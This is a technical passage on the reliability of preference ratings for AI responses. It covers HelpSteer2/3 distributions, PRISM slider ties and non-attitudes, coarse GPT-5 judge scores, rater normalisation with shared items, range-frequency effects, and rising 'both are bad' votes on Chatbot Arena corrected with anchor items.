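Graded preferences record more directly how far apart people think two responses are. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, used the same grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers left out 0 to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look for small differences.

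Even so, 0 was the most common final score, at 22% of the pairs. Each final score was the rounded average of the three closest grades, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues also discarded pairs for which those three grades spanned more than two points. A pair could therefore score 0 only if all three grades were "slightly better" and the annotators disagreed about which response was better. A tie in PRISM, by contrast, comes from one person who rated two responses about the same.

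Another 33% of the pairs had a final score of "slightly better" in one direction or the other, so the annotators together saw at most a slight difference in more than half of the dataset. The remaining 45% were scored "better" or "much better".

The annotators had also rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale, and the differences between these ratings correlated strongly with the preferences (Pearson's r = 0.90). The match was poorest for pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of these pairs. Equal ratings on a five-point scale are therefore much weaker evidence of equal quality than equal ratings on a 100-point slider, which can record smaller differences.

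The preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference were mostly stronger than those in the earlier dataset. Wang and colleagues divide HelpSteer3-Preference into four parts and compare each part's distribution with the earlier one. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that ends in April 2023, and WildChat, a larger collection that ends a year later. The companies Scale AI and Translated supplied the annotators.

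| Data | Prompts | Annotators | Peak of the distribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | ShareGPT | Scale AI | near 0 | 1.72 |
| HelpSteer3, general | WildChat | Scale AI | near −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science and engineering | WildChat | Scale AI | near −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | ShareGPT | Scale AI | near −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | ShareGPT | Translated | near 0 | 1.70 |

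The average score in every row is close to 0, so the standard deviation mainly reflects how strong the preferences were. If half the pairs scored −2 and half scored 2, the standard deviation would be 2. All the figures exclude pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely. HelpSteer3-Preference also excludes any pair that an annotator marked as having no valid response, which probably removed some sets whose ratings were clustered at the low end.

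Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker preferences in the multilingual part. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments than Translated's annotators did. The ShareGPT prompts may also have been easier, because people expected less of the models in early 2023, and models differ less on easy prompts.

Neither explanation fits the whole table. HelpSteer2-Preference and the code prompts both used annotators from Scale AI and prompts from ShareGPT, but the HelpSteer2-Preference distribution peaks near 0 and the code distribution has two peaks. Coding answers may be easier to tell apart, since a program often either works or fails. Scale AI could also have changed its training between the two projects, and the responses came from different models.

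Weaker preferences in one dataset therefore don't prove that its responses were more alike. A developer would need both groups of annotators to grade some of the same pairs to tell whether the difference comes from the responses or from the annotators' habits.

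## Telling poor responses from harsh raters and coarse scales

Someone who rates four responses 6, 8, 10 and 12 may have read four bad answers, or may rate nearly everything that low. Four ratings of 50 may mean that the responses were mediocre, or that the person never touched the sliders. Even widely spread ratings can mislead, because someone with no real opinion may put the sliders anywhere. Other ratings by the same person, or other people's ratings of the same responses, can often show which explanation is right.

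### Harsh, lenient and extreme raters

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists in Chinese painting scored paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and colour. The harshest expert's scores averaged 2.30 and the most generous expert's averaged 3.65. The experts differed even more in how often they used the ends of the scale, with 1s and 5s making up 10% of one expert's scores and 81% of another's. They differed this much even though they had all seen reference paintings for each score and could look at them again during the task.

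Some of the difference may come from the paintings. The experts worked in three panels of five, and each panel rated its own 50 paintings. Two experts on the same panel saw the same paintings, so any difference between their averages comes from the experts. If the 2.30 and the 3.65 came from different panels, one panel may have had better paintings. But the researchers chose good, medium and poor paintings for every panel, so the paintings are unlikely to explain a range from 10% to 81%.

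Harshness and a taste for extreme scores affect response sets differently. A harsh rater lowers the level of every set. A rater who mostly uses the ends of the scale makes sets look wide, and one who stays within a small part of it makes them look bunched. (Kirk and colleagues' centrality and expressivity measure these two habits.)

The easiest check is to look at the person's other sets. If someone rates one set 6, 8, 10 and 12 and another 70, 75, 80 and 90, general harshness doesn't explain the low set. If all six of a PRISM participant's opening sets lie below 20, harshness becomes plausible but not certain. Because the models were chosen at random, bad luck with models should partly even out over six conversations. But participants wrote their own prompts, and someone who keeps asking for things that models refuse to do will keep getting poor responses.

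Harshness usually cancels out when ratings are compared within a set, except near the bottom of the scale. A person who rates 50 points lower than most people has to give a 1 to responses that others would rate 20, 35 and 50. The ratings then bunch at the bottom, which hides the differences between the responses.

PRISM's participants don't seem to have been unusually harsh or generous as a group. Broukhim and colleagues compared the original ratings of 200 PRISM responses with those of new participants who read the same text. The new ratings were only 0.41 points higher on average. Individual participants could still have been harsh or generous, since their ratings would cancel out in the average.

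### Sliders left at 50 or pushed to the end

Kirk and colleagues found spikes in the PRISM ratings at 1, 50 and 100. An untouched slider records a 50, so a 50 can mean that the participant found the response average or that they didn't rate it. Four 50s have a range of zero and count as bunched under any cut-off, even if the participant didn't judge any of the responses.

Partly completed sets are harder to notice. Suppose a participant likes one response, moves its slider to 90 and leaves the other three at their starting value of 50. The top-rated response is probably the participant's favourite, but the 40-point gap doesn't measure how strongly they preferred it, and the tie between the other three doesn't show that they judged them equal.

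Comparing the number of 50s with the numbers of 48s, 49s, 51s and 52s gives a rough estimate of how many 50s are sliders left at their default. If the neighbouring values have about 400 ratings each and 50 has 2,000, about 1,600 of the 50s may be defaults. Some of those may instead come from people who chose the middle on purpose, and the comparison can't identify which individual ratings are defaults. It is better to have the software record whether the person moved each slider, or require them to move it before continuing.

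The spikes at 1 and 100 are less suspicious, because people sometimes find a response terrible or perfect. But the ends are also the easiest positions to hit, since dragging the handle too far still gives exactly 1 or 100. They also hide differences, because someone who gives the first response 100 can't rate a better one any higher. An auditor should therefore count ties at 1, 50 and 100 separately from ties elsewhere.

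Practice can rule out the simple problem of people not knowing how to use the slider. *Affective Color Scales for Colormap Data Visualizations* (2025) reports an experiment on how strongly people associate colours with emotions. Participants first had to move the slider to each end and to two points in between, and they tried again if they missed. The researchers also asked them to use the full range of the scale. That makes sense for comparing colours with one another, but it would be a bad instruction for finding sets of responses whose ratings are bunched low, because a person who follows it may spread four terrible responses across the whole slider.

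### Ratings without a settled opinion behind them

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The term comes from work in the 1960s that found people's answers to the same political questions months apart were often only weakly related. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing happens when people rate AI responses. If so, some wide sets contain responses that the rater couldn't really tell apart.

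Their test checks whether the same person rates similar material differently. They used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, found pairs of similar prompts rated by one person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it is about one standard deviation of the differences in their data. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

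This percentage isn't an error rate, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, and a consistent rater could give a good response 80 and a bad one 40.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger group of pairs, because a robustness check in the appendix found that 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity were inconsistent. The prompts were identical in 26,582 of those pairs. PRISM has only 27,172 turns, and people rarely type the same prompt twice, so most of these identical-prompt pairs are probably different responses to one prompt in the same turn. A 15-point difference between two such responses is an ordinary preference, so the 56.4% is weak evidence of how consistent people are.

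The strongest evidence comes from 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The two ratings in a pair differed by 35 points on average. One participant said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers judged 25 of the pairs to be non-attitudes and another 14 to be constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For example, one participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Of the remaining five, four were apparent mistakes and one was a real but unsettled opinion.

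These 44 cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for differing by at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues didn't select the identical responses they found from different models that way, and the ratings of those responses typically differed by 1 point. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and other small talk count as non-attitudes because the researchers could not think of a real preference that people might have about it.

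Some of the 44 may not be repeated judgments. In one case, the participant thanked the model, and the reply mentioned its earlier tips on investing. The model is unlikely to have written exactly the same reply in another conversation. More likely, it produced the text twice in one turn, since PRISM's later turns show two responses from one model. The two copies were rated 100 and 50. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a rating of exactly 50, so participants may have seen two identical texts and moved only one slider. PRISM's turn identifiers would show whether this happened.

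In a second analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, to compare each person's ratings across seven pairs of similar prompts. Of 673 pairs of ratings, 240 (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points. But four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of the children in danger. The other three pairs are a fairer test of consistency because they made the same request in different words. On these, 70.8% of people gave ratings within 15 points of each other and 16.7% gave ratings more than 30 points apart. One person gave a 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to the other. Three pairs are a small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

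The paper's claims about the consequences are less convincing. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. People in the less variable half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people in the other half. The abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent people, but if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The measure is also doubtful, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, and someone who notices this will look inconsistent.

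The researchers also report that filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulations, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they kept only the less variable half of raters, and for 11 when they kept only the more variable half. Some of these changes may therefore come from using a different group of raters, whether or not they are more consistent. The researchers say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

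Their practical advice is better than their estimates. They recommend showing each person 5% to 8% of the responses a second time, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeat ratings per person. For five people who each rate 2,000 responses, repeating 5% adds 500 ratings, which cost $250 at 50 cents each.

This works for professional annotators but not for a project like PRISM, whose participants gave about 49 ratings each. If 5% of items were repeated, each participant would have rated only two or three items twice, too few to show much about that person's consistency. A project with many short sessions can still pool the repeats across participants to estimate how noisy the ratings are overall. Repeats also can't detect a stable misunderstanding, since a person who reads "helpful" as "long" may rate consistently.

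### Equal ratings on coarse scales

A scale with few steps creates ties because raters have to give the same score to responses that differ slightly. A finer scale can also produce ties if raters use only some of its values.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found an extreme case of coarse scoring in an AI judge, a language model that rates responses in place of a person. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts separately, from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the response pairs tied. The reference labels that came with the data, which Landesberg treats as correct, tied for only 16%.

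Landesberg then took a different sample of 7,000 pairs, gave the same judge both responses at once and asked which was better, with a tie allowed. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response. When comparing those responses directly, the judge picked a winner for 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest differences in the reference labels to 94.1% for the largest. So the judge sometimes gave equal scores to responses it could easily tell apart in a direct comparison.

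The coarse scores alone may not have caused the ties. Reading two responses together can reveal differences that are easy to miss when reading each one separately, such as a fact that only one gets right. Landesberg also rounded the separate scores to 20 levels, saw almost no change and concluded that coarseness wasn't the only cause. That test can't show much, because the scores already had only about 20 values. A better test would get the judge to use more values and check whether the extra detail matched the reference labels.

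Direct comparison may have the opposite fault of picking winners when two responses are equally good, since the judge declared a tie for only 3.9% of the 7,000 pairs. The 97.9% figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only pairs in which the reference labels mark one response as better.

Equal ratings from people don't prove that the responses were equal either. The painting experts had five possible scores for 50 paintings. Even if an expert used each score ten times, 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs would tie. Yet when the experts compared about half of the pairs directly, individual experts declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of their comparisons. The expert who never declared a tie must have given many paintings equal scores and then, almost certainly, chosen between some of them. Similarly, annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference often agreed on a preference between responses that they had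 rated equally helpful.

The numbers from GPT-5 shouldn't be applied to people, though. An AI judge writes a score and may favour round numbers, while PRISM's participants moved a slider and never saw the number. People's ratings are also noisier, so two equally good responses will often get slightly different ratings on a slider. When people in Broukhim and colleagues' study declared a tie, their slider ratings were usually close. Nearly equal slider positions are therefore better evidence of indifference than the AI judge's tied scores, except at 1, 50 and 100.

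A team can check its own ties by asking the same raters to compare a sample of tied pairs directly, varying which response comes first and including some pairs of identical texts. If raters pick a winner for 60% of the ordinary ties but only 10% of the identical texts, they have a real preference in most of the tied pairs. If the two rates are similar, the direct comparisons add little information.

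### How reliable one rating is

Even a careful rating by someone with a clear opinion may say little about what other people would think. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this. Broukhim and colleagues divide the variance of ratings into three parts: differences between responses, differences between raters (some are harsher), and everything else, which includes personal taste and chance. If V stands for variance, the ICC for one rater is

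ICC(2,1) = V_response / (V_response + V_rater + V_other)

For an average over k raters, the last two parts shrink:

ICC(2,k) = V_response / [V_response + (V_rater + V_other) / k]

The value is 1 if ratings depend only on the response and 0 if the response makes no difference. For text, it was .241 for one rater and .738 for the average of about nine raters. About a quarter of the variance in single ratings therefore came from the responses, and the rest came from the raters, their tastes and chance. The uncertainty is moderate, with 95% confidence intervals of .170 to .299 for one rater and .646 to .792 for the average.

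The second number follows from the first:

ICC(2,k) = k × ICC(2,1) / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC(2,1)]

With 8.9 raters, the formula gives .74. By a common convention, reliability below .5 is poor, .5 to .75 is moderate, and above .75 is good. By the same formula, text ratings like these would need four raters to reach .5 and ten to reach .75.

In PRISM, one person rates each set of responses, so ratings bunched at the low end are good evidence that this person disliked the responses but weak evidence that others would. Averaging the four ratings in a set doesn't correct for a harsh rater, because the harshness affects all four, so the average has to include other raters.

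Careful raters can still produce a low ICC. If one person likes detailed answers and another likes short ones, their disagreement lowers the ICC even if both rate consistently. The ICC also depends on how much the responses differ. Suppose the variance between responses is 100 and the other two variances add up to 300, which gives an ICC of .25. If the project switches to models that give more similar responses, and the variance between responses falls to 25, the ICC falls to .08 even though the raters are as careful as before. Datasets full of bunched sets will therefore tend to have low reliability, and a project that reports the ICC should also report the three variances.

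### What normalising removes

A common way to deal with harsh and generous raters is to normalise each person's ratings. One method, mean-centring, subtracts the person's average from each of their ratings. The user study for *IKIWISI* (2025), a tool for checking AI models that interpret images, used this method because some participants rated generously and others stayed within a narrow range. Standardising, or z-scoring, also divides by the person's standard deviation, as Kirk and colleagues do with the PRISM ratings.

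Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each rate four responses. Ana and Cara get equally good responses, but Ana rates hers 50 points lower. Ben has the same standards as Cara but gets only poor responses. All three also rate the same two extra responses, the shared items.

| Rater | Own four responses | After mean-centring | Two shared items | Corrected with shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (harsh) | 10, 20, 30, 40 | −15, −5, 5, 15 | 5, 25 | 60, 70, 80, 90 |
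| Ben (saw poor responses) | 10, 20, 30, 40 | −15, −5, 5, 15 | 55, 75 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Cara | 60, 70, 80, 90 | −15, −5, 5, 15 | 55, 75 | 60, 70, 80, 90 |

Mean-centring corrects for Ana's harshness. The responses she rated were as good as Cara's, and now their ratings match. But Ben's ratings match too, even though he saw only poor responses, so the best of them, which he rated 40, looks as good as the one Cara rated 90.

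Standardising removes more. If someone rates only one set, the three cases in PRISM's footnote become nearly identical. The sets 88, 90, 92, 94 and 6, 8, 10, 12 both become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, and the widely spread set 10, 35, 65, 90 becomes −1.32, −0.50, 0.50, 1.32. With many sets per person, the loss is smaller because a low set still stands out from that person's other ratings, but standardising still magnifies small differences for a person who mostly saw similar responses.

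Neither method changes the order of one rater's ratings, so a developer who keeps every pair and uses only the order gets the same preference pairs with or without normalising. Normalising matters when a project uses the level of the ratings, or applies the same minimum gap between ratings to every rater. Projects should keep the original ratings, since nobody can recover them from the normalised ones without each rater's mean and standard deviation.

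### Separating raters from responses with shared items

The shared items solve the problem in the table. Ana's ratings of them average 15 and the other raters' average 65, so she rates 50 points lower than they do. Adding 50 to her ratings gives 60, 70, 80 and 90. Ben rated the shared items just as Cara did, so his ratings, including the low ones, need no correction.

The reason this works is clearest in a simple model of a rating:

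rating = quality of the response + rater's offset + chance

A quality of 10 to 40 with an offset of 0 fits Ben's original ratings as well as a quality of 60 to 90 with an offset of −50. We cannot tell which is right from responses that only Ben saw, however many there are, but we can from the shared items, because changing their quality to fit Ben's ratings would worsen the fit to Ana's and Cara's.

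Real ratings also vary by chance, so two shared items are rarely enough. If a single rating typically strays by 20 points, an offset estimated from two items is off by about 14 points (20/√2), even if the quality of the items is known exactly. With 16 items, the error falls to 5 points, but for a person who rates only 50 responses, those items would take up about a third of the task. In such projects it may be better to estimate offsets for groups, or to shrink each person's estimated offset towards zero when it is based on little data.

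The shared items should include poor, middling and good responses, because people differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in how harsh they are. If most people rate a poor item 30 and a good one 70, but one person rates them 45 and 55, that person's 10-point gap corresponds to a 40-point gap for most people. A 5-point gap in their other sets may then correspond to about 20 points, and a set that looks bunched may only reflect their narrow use of the scale. The items should also resemble the rest of the task, since someone may be harsh about political answers and generous about recipes.

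We can compare raters' harshness even if they don't all rate the same items. If Ana and Ben rate some of the same responses, and Ben and Cara rate others in common, we can compare Ana with Cara through Ben, although each extra link adds error. The painting experts' three panels weren't linked this way, so the researchers can compare experts within a panel but can't tell from the individual scores whether a whole panel was harsh or its paintings were poor.

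This problem is worse in PRISM, because only the participant who wrote a prompt rated the responses to it. Broukhim and colleagues' new ratings partly fill the gap. If the original participant rated both responses low but about nine new readers rated them around 70, the responses were probably not bad in general. That doesn't prove the participant was harsh, because they knew what they wanted to find out and may have seen that neither response answered it.

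## How the other responses and the passage of time move ratings

Using shared items to correct for harsh raters works if each person's standard stays the same. But people judge a response partly against others they have seen, so their standard can change. An average answer looks better next to three bad ones, and an answer that impressed people in 2023 may disappoint them a year later.

### Two theories of how people judge against a reference

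Adaptation-level theory, which comes from the psychologist Harry Helson, holds that people compare each thing with an average of what they have experienced. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write its simplest form as

J_i = k · (S_i − S̄)

where J_i is the judgment of item i, S_i is its actual value, S̄ is the average value, and k converts the result to the rating scale. If the average quality of responses rises, the judgment of every fixed response falls by the same amount. The gaps between responses don't change. The effect resembles mean-centring, except that raters do it in their heads.

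Range–frequency theory, which Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, replaces the average with two other quantities. R_i is how far the item lies along the range from the worst item to the best, and F_i is how high it ranks:

R_i = (S_i − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

F_i = (i − 1) / (N − 1)

J_i = w · R_i + (1 − w) · F_i

Here i is the item's rank counting from the worst, N is the number of items, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In experiments, w has often been near 0.5.

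The table applies both theories to three invented response sets, with w = 0.5 and k = 1, as if we knew the true quality of each response.

| Quality of the responses | Range–frequency judgment | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 70, 100 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −45, −15, 15, 45 |
| 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −15, −5, 5, 15 |
| 70, 72, 74, 100 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 1 | −9, −7, −5, 21 |

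Under both theories, a response with a quality of 70 looks good beside a 10 and a 40 and bad beside an 80 and a 90, but the predicted gaps between ratings differ. Under adaptation-level theory, ratings of the set of good responses stay within a narrow range. Under range–frequency theory, they fill the scale just as ratings of the mixed set do. In the last row, the response with a quality of 72 lies only 2/30 of the way up the range but a third of the way up the ranking, so its judgment under range–frequency theory is 0.20. On a 100-point slider, responses of quality 70, 72 and 74 would each be rated about 20 points from the next.

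Tripp and Brown tested the theories by giving each student 69 payments totalling 966 credits and asking how satisfied they were with each payment, from 1 to 7. One group received mostly payments near the top of the range and a few low ones, while the other received mostly payments near the bottom and a few high ones. Average satisfaction was 4.49 in the first group and 3.77 in the second. If people compared each payment only with the mean, the groups should have been equally satisfied, because the mean was the same for both. Still, when Tripp and Brown fitted the models to each of the 37 participants they kept, range–frequency theory did better than the simple reference model for 21 people and worse for 16, so it probably doesn't describe everyone.

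The table also exaggerates the effect, because it leaves out raters' memory of responses they saw before these four. In PRISM's later turns, participants rated two similar responses high and close together. If they had rescaled every set from scratch, they would have put the worse response in each pair at the bottom of the slider.

### Stretched ratings when everything is good

Researchers who build synthetic voices usually ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and average the results. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, examined how much these averages depend on the other recordings in the test. They started from an existing dataset in which listeners had rated 187 systems of widely varying quality. They then ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. Each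 of the 200 new listeners took only one test.

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any of the top 11 systems. When new listeners heard only those 11, many of them gave 1s, although five of the 11 were recordings of human speech. This tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the items is called range-equalizing bias. The effect was only partial. Listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they seem to have kept some sense of absolute quality.

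The lowest-ranked of the 11 systems scored 1.28 points lower than it originally had, a large drop on a five-point scale. Several of the best systems scored slightly higher than before. If the new listeners had been harsher in general, those scores should have fallen too, so harsher listeners may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it.

Cooper and Yamagishi also counted how many of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems had significantly different scores. The original test separated 2 pairs, and the new tests separated 11, 17, 25 and 25 as the range of quality narrowed. They conclude that a wide range of quality hides differences between similar systems. The increase across the new tests is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the number of ratings per system also rose, from 128 to 256 and then to 384 in the last two tests, which makes differences easier to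 detect. The comparison with the original test is more convincing, because that test separated only 2 pairs with 304 ratings per system, while the new test with 93 systems separated 11 with only 128.

The same bias can make good AI responses look more different in quality than they are. A rater who has seen responses of every quality might rate four good answers 88, 90, 92 and 94, while a rater who has seen only good answers might give the same four 55, 70, 82 and 95. A developer who keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by more than 10 points would get no pairs from the first rater and all six from the second.

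Those six pairs may well be useful because, if the speech result carries over, people who see only good responses can find real differences that others miss. But the 40-point gap still isn't evidence that one answer is excellent and another mediocre.

A very bad response instead pushes the ratings of the others closer together. Under the range part of Parducci's formula, responses of quality 60, 70 and 80 get values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a response of quality 0 changes these values to 0.75, 0.88 and 1. One of PRISM's models often produced a single word, and these outputs may have made the other responses in their sets look more alike.

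This makes it risky to compare rating ranges between projects. If PRISM's participants had rated a group of closely related models and used an equally wide range, that wouldn't prove that these models differed as much as the original ones. The participants could have used more of the slider for smaller differences.

Cooper and Yamagishi end with the speech system Tacotron 2, which scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in results from 2022. They stress that these scores can't be validly compared, because the listeners, sentences and training data all differed. Testing whether standards rise over time requires people to keep rating the same unchanged systems.

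### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena provides this, because its visitors can vote that "both are bad" as well as choose a winner or a tie. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast on the site between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs in which neither model should have changed. These "frozen" models are either dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, or models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) are public and fixed.

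Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a threshold:

BothBad = 1{max(q_a, q_b) < r}

Here q_a and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts. The expression equals 1 if both answers fall below r, and 0 otherwise. If the answers have qualities of 55 and 40 and r is 50, the voter picks the first. If r rises to 60, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better.

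For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), a tenth of the average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Between these periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Multiplying the monthly figure of 1.71 points by 15 months gives about 26 points, but Chen and colleagues' month-by-month estimates show a rise of 17.8 points between May 2023 and August 2024, or about 1.2 a month. Because 92% of the votes date from 2024, the 1.71 mostly describes that year. Most pairs were also on the site only briefly, and half of the votes went to pairs that voters judged over about two months or less, so the long trend comes from joining many short ones. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise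 was 1.10 points a month.

When one model was clearly stronger overall, it won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. In 2024, that share changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The evidence for 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points and then partly recovered, but the early months had few votes and few models.

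The threshold formula doesn't guarantee this stability. When r rises, some comparisons that would have had a winner become "both are bad". The stronger model's share stays the same only if it would have won those comparisons about as often as it wins the rest. Chen and colleagues expected stability because people can compare two answers on a screen without remembering a standard.

The rise in standards also hid a large improvement in the models from anyone who tracked quality by the share of "both are bad" votes. Going by their ratings, a model from the August 2024 votes would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

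### Whether the voters really changed

The pool of voters changed over these months, so harsher people may have joined. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. For the same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. The site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or office.

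Later newcomers were harsher too, choosing "both are bad" on their first recorded vote 1.25 points more often for each month later that they arrived. They can't have learned to be harsher by voting on Arena, unless they had used it before from another address. Voters also didn't become harsher right after seeing a strong model. That doesn't contradict the speech experiment, in which listeners heard only good recordings for a whole session, because a single strong response may be too little to change anyone's standard.

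Other changes could still have lowered the quality of the answers or changed how people voted:

- **Prompts.** People may have asked harder questions over time. The rise was 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, content, difficulty tags and the length of the prompt and conversation. For easy, single-turn prompts in English it was 1.30.
- **Model settings.** A company can run a fixed model with new instructions or a new length limit. The rise was 1.41 points for dated OpenAI and Anthropic models and 2.12 for models with public weights.
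- **The website.** The software behind the voting page changed 56 times. Counting only the trends between changes, the rise was between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on whether the analysis used all the changes or only the 11 major ones.

The estimates were positive in all 28 versions of the analysis, but some were well below 1.71. Answer length can reveal a change in settings, and only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked kept a stable length. One version used only pairs of these stable models, and its estimate was a rise of 1.16 points. Some of the main estimate may therefore come from changes in the models' answers, though most of it probably doesn't.

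Differences between prompts are the hardest explanation to rule out because the data doesn't include the text of prompts or answers. Two prompts can have the same difficulty tags even if one is a trick question that nearly every model fails. Chen and colleagues estimate how strong such hidden differences would need to be to explain the whole trend. Assuming they affected the trend as strongly as the recorded features did, prompts would have to account for about 23% of the variation in votes, while the recorded features account for 2%. This makes the explanation unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

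Even if the change was in the voters, we can't tell from the votes whether they raised their threshold or looked more closely and noticed more mistakes. We also can't tell whether better models caused the change. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit equally well. The drift may also be faster or slower for paid annotators today, because the data ends in August 2024 and comes from visitors who chose to compare chatbots.

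Standards can also loosen over time. Chen and colleagues mention an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply although the work did not improve as much.

### Correcting the drift with anchor items

An anchor item is a fixed response that a project asks people to rate repeatedly. If its ratings change, the response can't be the reason. The frozen models on Arena served roughly the same purpose.

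Chen and colleagues tested whether such references can remove the drift. They studied 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. The "both are bad" share for pairs with these models rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the models. For each model, they used only pairs without it to estimate how the share changed from month to month, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

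For example, suppose voters reject both answers in 10% of a model's comparisons in January and 20% in July. On the reference pairs, that share rises from 15% to 23%. Subtracting this 8-point rise from the model's 10-point rise leaves 2 points that may reflect a change in the model.

The correction removes any effect the models share, including that of harder prompts. It is therefore useful even if nobody knows why votes became harsher, but its success isn't evidence that the voters changed. Chen and colleagues point out that anchors that fix both the prompt and the response are stricter than frozen models, which still answer new prompts.

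With slider ratings, a project can compare the anchors' averages in different months. If individual ratings of an anchor typically differ from their average by 20 points, an average of 100 ratings is off by about 2 points, and the difference between two monthly averages is off by about 3. To collect those 100 ratings, the project can show one anchor to each of 100 people, so measuring a shared drift takes much less of each person's time than measuring how harshly each person rates.

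One anchor isn't enough if people also start to stretch or compress the scale. Suppose a poor anchor's average falls from 30 in January to 20 in July, while a good anchor stays at 80. Adding the same number to every July rating would be wrong. Instead, the project can map the July range from 20 to 80 onto the January range from 30 to 80:

January equivalent = 30 + (July rating − 20) × 50/60

A July rating of 50 then becomes 55. Anchors near 1 or 100 work badly for this because their ratings have little room to move. A project that runs for years should also add new anchors before retiring old ones, so that people rate both during the same months.

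Anchors make shifts in raters' standards measurable but don't prevent them. Audio researchers have long used anchors. In a MUSHRA test, listeners rate several versions of a recording, including a clean reference and deliberately degraded anchors. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) reports that two variants of this test produced scores within 3.38 points of each other in one experiment. The researchers suggest that training and a few example questions helped listeners use the scale consistently. But *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) lists range-equalizing bias among MUSHRA's remaining problems, and Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study in which scores changed with the mix of good and bad recordings even though the anchors stayed the same.

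Raters shouldn't know which items are anchors. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) found that one group of listeners rated the same kind of degraded sound much lower when it served as an anchor than when it appeared among similar sounds, and suggests this happened because their training had explicitly mentioned "anchors". It is also better not to put a terrible anchor in every response set, since it could push the ratings of the other responses together.

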